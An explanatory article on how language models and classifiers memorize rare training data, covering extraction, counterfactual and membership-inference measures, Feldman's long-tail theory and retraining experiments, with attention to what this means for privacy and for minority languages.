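# Why sparse regions of training data get memorized and who bears the cost

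## What memorization means and how it is measured

In machine learning, a model memorizes a training example when it retains details of that example it would not have learned from the rest of its data. For example, a model that completes a stranger's phone number has memorized it from one or a few documents, whereas it can learn that Paris is the capital of France from thousands. Memorization matters for privacy because training data contain personal details, and for copyright because models sometimes reproduce long passages of books. It also raises a question of fairness if it affects small languages, niche genres and minority communities more than the material that dominates the data.

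Whether rare text appears more or less memorized than repeated text depends on how memorization is measured. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the opening of passages from their training data. The models were more likely to continue a passage word for word if the data contained more copies of it, and they seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained hundreds of small models on different portions of a news collection. Among about 38,000 articles with at least one near-copy, those with more copies tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). Both results stand because the two groups measured different quantities. A claim such as "models memorize minority languages more" is therefore ambiguous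 unless its author names the measure.

### Tokens, loss and epochs

Language models work on tokens, the pieces that software cuts text into before training. A short, common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In the training data of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested, fifty tokens came to about 25 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), "lamb" should receive a high probability after "Mary had a little" and "the" a low one, although "the" is the more common word.

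During training, the software computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One full pass over the data is an epoch. Developers often train large models for a single epoch, but a document that appears on forty websites is still used in training forty times. The procedure doesn't distinguish between learning general patterns and storing particular texts, because the loss on a sentence falls both when the model learns grammar and when it stores the sentence.

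Suppose a village newsletter contains the line "The spare key for the chapel is under the blue watering can" and appears once in a model's training data. Each word counts as one token here. The line and the numbers given for it below are invented, but the real measures use the same arithmetic.

### Verbatim extraction

A tester splits a training sentence into a prefix ("The spare key for the chapel is under") and a suffix ("the blue watering can"), gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. The tester usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Carlini and colleagues used fifty-token suffixes and counted a string as extractable only if greedy decoding reproduced the suffix exactly.

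Suppose the correct continuation is "the blue watering can" and the model, given the correct words so far, assigns 0.6 to "the", 0.3 to "blue", 0.5 to "watering" and 0.9 to "can". After "under the", it assigns 0.4 to "old". Greedy decoding therefore produces "the old watering can", and the exact test records no memorization. An approximate test gives credit for three of the four words. Such partial scores need careful interpretation. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a record about a Jane Doe who lives in the United States. The model's version has John Doe, the wrong pronoun and the United Kingdom, but it still scores 0.7, mostly from matching tokens in the sentence's ordinary wording.

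A tester can also sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. The chance of getting the exact suffix in one try is then the product of the four probabilities:

$$p_z = 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.081$$

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the number of tries *n* that a tester needs for at least one success with probability *p*:

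$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The greedy test missed the chapel key sentence, although a stranger would have a 90% chance of extracting it with 28 tries, which would take a few minutes.

Mistaking predictable text for memorized text is at least as common an error as missing memorized text. A model may produce a training passage simply because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, would reproduce ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 7.54% of the endings from its training data, and it reproduced endings from comparable passages outside the data about 24% as often. They therefore accept an extraction claim only when the probability the model assigns to a passage exceeds a threshold set on comparable text outside the training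 data.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compared the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its probability after unrelated prefixes. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, whether or not that sentence was in its training data. By this criterion, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorized were merely common. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because they checked the criterion against retrained models on only 50 prefix–suffix pairs of natural text, but the finding that the usual test overcounts memorization agrees with the Wikipedia result.

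Matched text is hard to choose for material that the training data covers thinly. For example, a low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many speakers it has. Comparing training passages in that language with unseen passages in English would confuse memorization with the model's weaker grasp of the language. The unseen passages have to come from the same language, and preferably from the same kind of source, but such text is scarce.

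### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang and colleagues took another route and defined memorization by what happens when the example is absent. For a training example *x*,

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the data, *A(S)* is the model trained on it, and *M* is the model's performance on *x*, in this case the share of tokens it predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. The first term averages *M* over models trained on *x*, and the second averages it over models trained without *x*. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so for each document, about 100 models trained on it and 300 did not.

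In the chapel example, models trained on the newsletter predict "the", "watering" and "can" correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75. Models trained without it still predict "the" from grammar and "can" from the phrase "watering can", for an accuracy of 0.50. The sentence's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.25.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment that shows why a score of this kind should be high for unfamiliar material. An English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from the grammar and meaning, but the English speaker has to store it nearly letter by letter. The English speaker therefore memorizes more, even though both recite the same text.

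A low counterfactual memorization score can mean either that the model could predict the text without having seen it or that it failed to learn the text even after seeing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest examples scored low for the second reason, and many of these were badly formatted or in foreign languages. So a low score on minority-language text is weak evidence of safety unless the models trained on that text also predict it accurately.

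### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has the sentence and wants to find out whether the model trained on it. This can be harmful in itself, because if the training data are one clinic's records, membership reveals that a person was a patient there. The attacker measures the model's loss on the sentence, which is 3.6 bits with the probabilities above (the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.081). The attacker then trains comparable models without the newsletter and finds losses near 11 bits, so a loss of 3.6 bits is hard to explain unless the sentence was in the original model's training data.

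The true-positive rate of such an attack is the share of training records it correctly flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside records it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the probability that the attack scores a random training record as more likely to be a member than a random outside record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

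*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to argue against averages of this sort. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everybody else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Their average accuracy is the same, but B is useless, while A is a serious threat to the users it identifies. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This rate can differ widely from an average measure in practice. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes an attack on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that had an AUC of 74% but found only 12.4% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%.

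The 0.1% in attack A could be the speakers of one small language. Measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate does not by itself reveal that this group is affected, because the true-positive rate is still an average over all records. Revealing that requires the worst-group rate, which is the leakage or copying rate of the most affected group.

### One sentence, forty copies

Now let forty websites carry the chapel sentence. The model learns it perfectly, and the measures part ways.

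| Measure | On one page | On forty pages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy verbatim extraction | Fails, with three words of four correct | Succeeds |
| Counterfactual memorization of one page | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Membership inference about the sentence | Possible | Easy |
| Membership inference about one particular page | Possible | Close to guessing |

The counterfactual score falls sharply because a model trained without one of the forty pages has almost certainly trained on some of the others. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured both this score and text overlap in one experiment. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers, in which some records were unique and others came in groups of five near-identical versions. Records with near-copies had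 about a third of the counterfactual score of unique ones (0.495 against 1.410), but the model's answers to their questions overlapped with the true text about five times as much (0.363 against 0.070 on a standard similarity score).

A model can learn to predict a string from other strings that share its patterns, as well as from copies of the string itself. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequency. By a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorized first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual measure, which compares the model with models that trained on no copy of the string, reversed this order. The most frequent string was built from patterns that many other strings shared, so a model could largely predict it without having trained on it.

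Even without any repetition, membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently identified as part of a model's training data. The attack was right about 713 of them, but none was practically extractable. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

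### Canaries and differential privacy

With natural text there is always some doubt about how much a model could have guessed. A canary removes the doubt. It is an artificial record, planted in the training data so that researchers can measure its later leakage. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues inserted the line "The random number is 281265017" and then ranked every possible nine-digit number by the probability the model gave it. The planted number came first. They turned the rank into a score called exposure:

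$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30. If the model hasn't memorized the canary, it ranks halfway down the list on average, which corresponds to an exposure of about 1, as Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same ranking to detect slight memorization where the model never generates the secret. This measure is clear, but a canary resembles nothing else in the data. A random number in an English sentence is a poor stand-in for a newspaper column in a small language, because the model can partly predict the column.

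Canaries measure leakage after training. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits it beforehand. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality means that adding or removing one record can increase the probability of any outcome by at most a factor set by ε, with δ as a small allowance for exceptions. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. If *S* is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the data", the inequality also limits the attacker's true-positive rate. With ε = 1 and δ negligible, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can reach a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%.

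Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record. Forty copies of a sentence are forty records, so the guarantee for all of them together weakens to a factor of *e* to the power 40ε, which is already about 55 at ε = 0.1. This is why Carlini and colleagues, in their work on repetition, call differential privacy ineffective against memorization of heavily duplicated text.

### Three senses of "sparse"

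Researchers call a region of the data sparse for at least three reasons, which are easier to distinguish in terms of subpopulations. A subpopulation is a set of examples that resemble one another, such as texts in one dialect or photographs of one kind of bird. A singleton is the only example from its subpopulation. The long tail consists of the many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Vitaly Feldman has proved, under certain assumptions, that an accurate model must memorize some of the long tail.

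A subpopulation may have *few examples*, such as two hundred posts in a dialect, each by a different person. It may have *few independent sources*, as when a language has a million sentences online, all from one newspaper. Or an example may have *few similar neighbours*, even inside a large subpopulation. In a collection of English news, for instance, one of the highest counterfactual scores that Zhang and colleagues publish belongs to an English press notice written entirely in capitals.

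An example may lack neighbours because it is valid but unusual, or because it is noise, such as a mislabelled example or a corrupted file. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, separate the two cases and criticize much research for lumping them together. A memorization score may be high for both an unusual but genuine dialect text and a garbled one, but the model benefits only from retaining the genuine text.

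The senses of memorization differ most for scripture. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), the clean text that exists for low-resource languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a large multilingual collection of web text, reports that 70% of 1,868 combinations of language and script draw more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and mostly from the Bible.

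Suppose a language's only digital text is one translation of the Bible, copied on thirty sites. The language is about as sparse as possible when measured by independent sources, since a handful of translators wrote all of its text, but it is dense when measured by neighbours, because every verse has twenty-nine near-duplicates. A tester would probably extract verses word for word from a model trained on this text, while the counterfactual score of any single page would be close to zero. The score would be much higher if the researcher removed all thirty copies instead of one page, because the model would then have no other text from which to learn the language. Differential privacy that treats each page as a separate record would do little to protect the translators.

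The number of real languages in this position is harder to establish. The *FineWeb2* figure counts the sites that documents come from, and two Bible sites may carry different translations or different books of the same translation. Settling the question would require counting repeated passages within each language.

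## Theory: why accurate models have to memorize rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can come close to the best achievable accuracy on long-tailed data unless it memorizes many singletons, which are examples that are the only ones of their kind in the training set. The algorithm has to memorize even some singletons that turn out to be useless.

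The proof is about classification, in which a model gives each input one label from a fixed list, so it deals with memorized labels and not with verbatim extraction. Feldman's score is counterfactual memorization, with performance measured as the probability that the model gives an example its recorded label.

### Useful and useless singletons

Suppose a classifier has to recognize birds in photographs. The photographs fall into many subpopulations, such as one species in close-up or another half hidden by leaves. A few are common and many are rare. In a training set of *n* photographs, some of the rare subpopulations appear once and others never appear.

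The gain from learning a singleton's label depends on how common its subpopulation is. If about one in every *n* photographs comes from that subpopulation, the gain is small, but hundreds of such subpopulations can together make up several percent of new photographs. If the subpopulation is far rarer, say one photograph in *n*², it will almost never come up again, so learning its label gains almost nothing. Feldman calls the first kind atypical and the second kind outliers.

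A singleton in the training data may be an outlier or the only example from an atypical subpopulation. The training data can't be used to distinguish the two, because each appears exactly once. An algorithm that skips singletons to avoid storing outliers therefore also gets the atypical subpopulations wrong.

The argument needs two conditions. First, the model must not be able to infer the singleton's label from the other examples, since otherwise it could get the singleton right without memorizing it. Second, learning the label of one photograph must change the model's predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this second condition coupling. Without it, a programmer could change a model's answers on exactly the *n* training photographs without affecting its accuracy on new ones. Coupling holds for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example,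 if the subpopulations form tight clusters. Feldman also proved it for some linear classifiers and argued that neural networks probably behave similarly.

### The cost of an unfitted singleton

With full coupling, the part of the theorem that deals with singletons is

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here *A* is the learning algorithm and err(*A*) is its expected error rate on new examples. The term opt is the lowest expected error rate that any algorithm could reach with the same number of training examples. *U* is the number of singletons in the training data that the trained model labels wrongly, and 𝔼 denotes an average over the random draw of the problem and its data. The remaining symbol, τ₁, is the cost of each unfitted singleton:

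$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In this formula α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the average is over all the frequencies a subpopulation may have. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1). So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that have appeared once. A model that mislabels such a subpopulation gets a share α of new cases wrong, which is τ₁ on average. The proof needs little beyond this observation and the assumption that labels carry no information about frequencies.

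Take 10,000 training examples and 2,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/10,000 each. These make up a fifth of the data, and the rest comes from common subpopulations that the model learns easily. The chance that a given rare subpopulation appears exactly once is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 0.368$$

About 736 of the 2,000 are therefore singletons. Each accounts for one new case in 10,000, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses 736/10,000, or about 7.4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with one that fits them. If there are only two labels, a model that guesses loses half as much. About 736 more subpopulations never appear in the training data, and even the best algorithm has to guess their labels.

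Now suppose another fifth of the data comes from 20 million outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 100 million, replacing some of the common material. They contribute about 2,000 training examples, nearly all of them singletons, so only 27% of the 2,736 singletons are now worth fitting. The subpopulations behind those 2,000 outliers make up 0.002% of new cases, so an algorithm that could identify the outliers would lose almost no accuracy by skipping them. Because the algorithm can't tell them apart from the useful singletons, fitting any one singleton raises expected accuracy by about 0.27/10,000, and skipping a random half of them lowers accuracy by 3.7 points.

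Memorization would barely improve accuracy if the data contained only outliers and common subpopulations, with nothing in between. Feldman proved that if no subpopulation has a frequency between a very low value θ and a modest multiple of 1/*n*, then τ₁ is at most 2θ. With θ = 1/(2*n*²), fitting none of the singletons adds at most 1/*n* to the error. For 10,000 examples that is 0.01 percentage points, even if singletons make up most of the data. Models therefore need to memorize because of subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*, and a good algorithm stores the outliers only because it cannot tell them apart from examples of those subpopulations.

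Long-tailed data have many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. If there are ten labels, not fitting the singletons adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate of about 15% that no algorithm could avoid. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which an image classifier trained with memorization suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples.

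The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a singleton's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best strategy is to fit it, even though the algorithm will then memorize some errors. But when a mislabelled photograph belongs to a well-covered subpopulation, the algorithm can infer the correct label from its neighbours, and memorizing the error can do harm.

### Small groups and varied groups

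Feldman also calculated how the same limit on memorization affects two groups of different sizes. Both groups have ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Capping the memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. Differential privacy imposes a cap of this kind, so the theory predicts that private training will reduce accuracy more for small groups.

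A group can also lose more because its data is more varied. With 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations, a group loses 3.1 points under the cap, about twice as much as the group of the same size with 5,000 subpopulations. The theory's rare subpopulations therefore shouldn't be equated with minority communities. Feldman points out that subpopulations depend on how the algorithm represents the data and need not match any category that people would recognize. A minority language with 10,000 documents has both common and rare subpopulations, and English has singletons too.

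The theorem also concerns only average accuracy. A dialect with one page among billions may well be an outlier in Feldman's sense. Memorizing that page would hardly change the model's average accuracy, but it might matter a good deal to the dialect's speakers.

### Storing irrelevant details

To satisfy Feldman's theorem, a model only has to store labels, and a label may be a single bit. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate model has to store much or all of a singleton, including useless details.

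One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of *d* random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. A test case is also a beginning of the string, cut off at another random point, so it may ask for almost any bit. An algorithm with one example cannot safely discard any of it. In the version without noise, a model whose error rate is within a small ε of the optimum must hold at least

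$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits about the example. The first factor is the average length of the example. The function *h* is the binary entropy, which is zero at zero, so as the model approaches the best possible accuracy it has to hold the whole example. With strings of 999 bits and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 429 bits out of an average of 500.

The other task is closer to labelling images. In each subpopulation, a few of *d* yes-or-no features are fixed, and coin flips decide the rest. A model needs only the fixed features to recognize another member of the subpopulation, but it cannot tell from a single example which features are fixed. It therefore has to store a substantial share of all *d* features, most of which are noise.

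Brown and colleagues measure this kind of memorization in bits, with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;M\mid P) = H(X\mid P) - H(X\mid M,P)$$

*P* is the true distribution of the data, *X* the training set, *M* the trained model, and *H* measures uncertainty. For an observer who knows everything about *P* but has never seen *X*, the formula measures how much the observer's uncertainty about *X* falls with access to *M*. General knowledge such as grammar does not count, because the observer already has it. For *n* examples of *d* bits each, near-optimal models in these tasks must store a fixed share of all *nd* bits. This includes peculiar details of unique examples from small subpopulations, which Brown and colleagues regard as the data most likely to be sensitive.

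The proof sets a minimum on how much information a model must store, but it does not guarantee that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues tested extraction separately on synthetic data from the second task. Simple attacks on the outputs of small trained classifiers recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits, though classifiers trained on random bits were an easy target.

### More examples, less to store

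Brown and colleagues' result depends on singletons, examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. If *N* subpopulations are equally common, about 37% of the examples in a training set of size *N* are singletons. A training set somewhat larger than *N* log *N* contains almost none, so the proof gives no useful bound. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extended the result to subpopulations with several examples.

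They found that the amount an accurate model must store falls as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the task. If the members of a subpopulation scatter around a centre in a *d*-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, a model with *k* examples has to store about *d*/*k* bits about them, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the task with fixed features and coin flips, the figure is about *d*/4^*k*. Going from one example to five divides the requirement by 5 in the first task and by 256 in the second. With several examples, the algorithm can average out accidental details and keep what the examples have in common.

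Suppose each example is a text by a different writer. At the first rate, a model needs to store only a fifth as much about a group of five writers as about the only writer in a group, or an average of a twenty-fifth as much about each of the five. Feldman and colleagues describe simple algorithms that come close to this minimum, but ordinary training is not guaranteed to do so. In a dataset with many subpopulations, those with fewer examples add more to the total that the model must store.

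This works only if the examples are independent. Thirty copies of one Bible translation contain only one set of accidental details, so in this theory a language with no other text is as sparse as one with a single document.

Such results also depend on how the model stores and releases what it has learned. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) concludes from several later papers that memorization can be unavoidable for some kinds of output or learner, but avoidable after a suitable randomized compression of the trained model. However, compression can reduce accuracy. Brown and colleagues proved that, in the next-bit task, losing any information about a certain set of examples raises the lowest error rate a model can reach.

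### Related languages and shared structure

The proofs about stored details assume that subpopulations are independent, so examples from one don't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, as long as useful and irrelevant details remain hard to tell apart. Feldman's theorem allows related subpopulations to have related labels, but it requires memorization only where the rest of the data leave a label uncertain.

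Icelandic and Faroese have related words and similar grammar, so a model trained on plenty of Icelandic can predict part of a Faroese sentence without any Faroese in its training data. This lowers the sentence's counterfactual score. But Icelandic text gives no clue to the names and local facts in the sentence. If the theory carries over to language models, a model should need to memorize less grammar and vocabulary for a small language with large relatives than for an isolated one, but about as many personal details.

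Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, show how strongly known structure can change the answer. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, with at least as many features as examples. Memorization here means that the model's error on its training data is well below σ², the variance of the random noise in those data. If the algorithm can assume nothing about the weights except that their effects have a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1, the best predictor has a training error of

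$$\frac{\sigma^4}{1+\sigma^2}$$

When σ² is 0.1, this comes to 0.009, so the best predictor fits more than nine tenths of the noise. When σ² is 10, it comes to 9.1, and the best predictor fits less than a tenth. If the algorithm is given the information that only a few weights matter, memorization is harmful unless the noise is extremely small. Feldman's conclusion therefore applies to problems with little noise and little structure that an algorithm can use. Personal facts such as telephone numbers fit that description better than grammar does.

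Memorizing a rare example can also help a model predict other examples that share its features. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied linear models where each example combines several features, some of which appear in only one example. They proved that a model that fits its training data can learn many of these features and predict correctly when they occur in new combinations. They also trained neural networks to add the values of three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each character separately could handle sums with two such characters, provided they had memorized the training data. Networks that took in all three as a single image did much worse. Similarly, a model that memorizes a rare word from one sentence may be able to use it in many others, so memorizing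 the word may help more than the frequency of the original sentence would suggest.

### From labels to text

These theorems are mostly about choosing labels, but Feldman and colleagues argue that generating text is more similar to this than it looks. At each step, a language model chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which is a classification problem with many labels. Similar contexts tend to have similar internal representations, so they form clusters, many of which are rare. It is therefore reasonable to expect some counterfactual memorization of rare text in accurate language models, but this is an argument by analogy, and nobody has proved the theorem for a real language model.

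The theory does not support the further claim that models will reproduce rare text word for word. A model can benefit from a rare document by predicting a few of its tokens better, as with the single word "watering" in the line about the chapel key. Verbatim extraction is much harder because every token must be correct. If a model's top choice is correct for 95% of tokens and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a fifty-token passage without error only about 8% of the time.

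*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a result about generated text that seems at first to contradict Feldman's. It shows that a base model, before any further tuning, should get arbitrary facts such as birthdays wrong at a rate at least equal to the share of those facts that appear once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. In the earlier case with 10,000 training examples, about as many rare subpopulations never appeared as appeared once. A base model that fits the distribution of language well also produces statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training data, and it has no way to get those right.

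The two results are compatible because the errors need not fall on the singletons. But Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model could avoid errors by reciting random training documents, and that it would then be a poor model of language. A model can predict text well in general without reciting its training documents.

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar conclusion for diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it in steps. The paper gives theoretical evidence that these models need memorization only in the steps with little noise left, which usually supply fine detail. Training on deliberately noisy images for the other steps reduced memorization without making the pictures worse.

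A classification model can also store information that it does not output. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that any model that fits every training label exactly has stored all the random noise in those labels, however well it predicts new cases. Stored information is a risk even when the model does not output it, because an attacker may find a way to extract it. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows that the memorization needed for accuracy is enough to allow full reconstruction of training data in stochastic convex optimization, a family of mathematically simple training problems. Whether anything similar holds for large language models is unknown.

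The theorems describe models that are close to the best achievable accuracy, and a real model may be far from it in a small language. A model that has learned almost nothing from a rare text leaves the text's author some privacy, but it also works poorly for the language's speakers. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory by retraining image classifiers without particular examples.

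## Retraining experiments: which examples a model depends on

The direct way to find out whether a model depends on an example is to retrain it without that example. But training is partly random, so comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence, and repeating the comparison for every example takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that doing this for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs.

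Their solution was to train a few thousand models, each on a random subset of the data. Each example is in some of the training sets and not in others, so the same models can be used to compute a counterfactual memorization score for every example's label. With 2,000 models, each trained on 70% of the data, each image is in about 1,400 training sets and missing from about 600. By their error formula, the typical error of a score is at most about 0.05.

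A random subset contains fewer examples of each group than the full data, which can inflate the scores of small groups. Suppose a text has one near-copy and each model trains on a quarter of the data. Of the models that lack the text, three quarters also lack the copy, so the text scores nearly as high as if it were unique. With the full data, the copy would always be there and the text's score would be close to zero. For images, the distortion seems small. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calculated true leave-one-out scores for 150 images and found that the subset scores tracked them closely.

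### Unusual photographs

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Memorization was rare on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, somewhat more than the roughly 2.6 points lost by removing the same number at random.

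More specifically, the long-tail theorem predicts that memorizing an unusual example should help with new examples of the same unusual kind. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" tested this by looking for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in the training data had to raise the share of models that labelled the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

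| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images matched with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 matched test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the matched images. As the theory predicts, each removed training image had done little for the model except help it with one or two similar pictures.

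Some of the benefit is an artefact of how the collections were made. When a training image had an influence above 40 points on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar scenes from different sets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the test on text classification, using an approximation instead of retraining, and also found that the highest-scoring examples tended to be atypical.

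### Tables, recipes and foreign languages

Zhang and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2021, using three English collections of about two million documents each. Unconventional text, such as tables, lists, passages in capitals and multilingual documents, had the highest scores. A soup recipe scored 0.58, as did a ceremonial acknowledgement in English and Arabic. Reports of particular news events scored in the middle. An article about stock options, written from a template that its website reused for different companies, scored 0.04.

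The same pattern appeared across websites. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, had high scores, as did Chinese Wikipedia pages that ended up in one of the collections. A site that generates a near-identical page for every US zip code had very low scores. Scores ranged from very low to very high among sites with few documents, but varied less among large sites. So having few documents from a source did not by itself lead to memorization, and whether those documents resembled the rest of the data mattered more. Some of the spread among small sites is chance, because the comparison used each site's 95th percentile, which for a site with fifty documents depends on two or three of them.

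These results are weak evidence about minority languages. A Chinese page in an English collection has few similar pages around it, but a model trained on plenty of Chinese would predict much of the page without having seen it. Some foreign-language text also scored low because the models had failed to learn it.

The size of the scores also depends on how the models were trained. The models had about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, although their accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five passes. A text's counterfactual score can therefore rise because the models trained without it get worse. Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which compares the model's loss on a text with the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in training. They prove that this measure never exceeds the counterfactual score. The 2021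 study's ranking of texts is probably more reliable than its scores, since separate groups of 192 models produced nearly the same ranking.

### Telling rare examples from errors

Feldman and Zhang found that images with memorization scores near 1 included mislabelled and highly ambiguous photographs as well as atypical ones.

Influence on other examples helps to separate useful memorized examples from errors. A memorized photograph is useful if it improves predictions for a similar test photograph, whereas errors seldom improve any predictions. In the news collection, the largest influence a document had on any unseen article generally rose with its memorization score, but dropped sharply for scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many documents in that range are low-quality text, which a model has to memorize to predict at all.

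Retraining experiments are much better at showing that an example is useful than that it is useless, because a useful example shows no influence if the test set contains nothing like it. This will happen most often with rare material, since test sets are much smaller than training sets. A genuine text in a small dialect could look like noise only because the test set has no other text in that dialect. A developer who removes "memorized noise" on this basis may remove the dialect from the training data.

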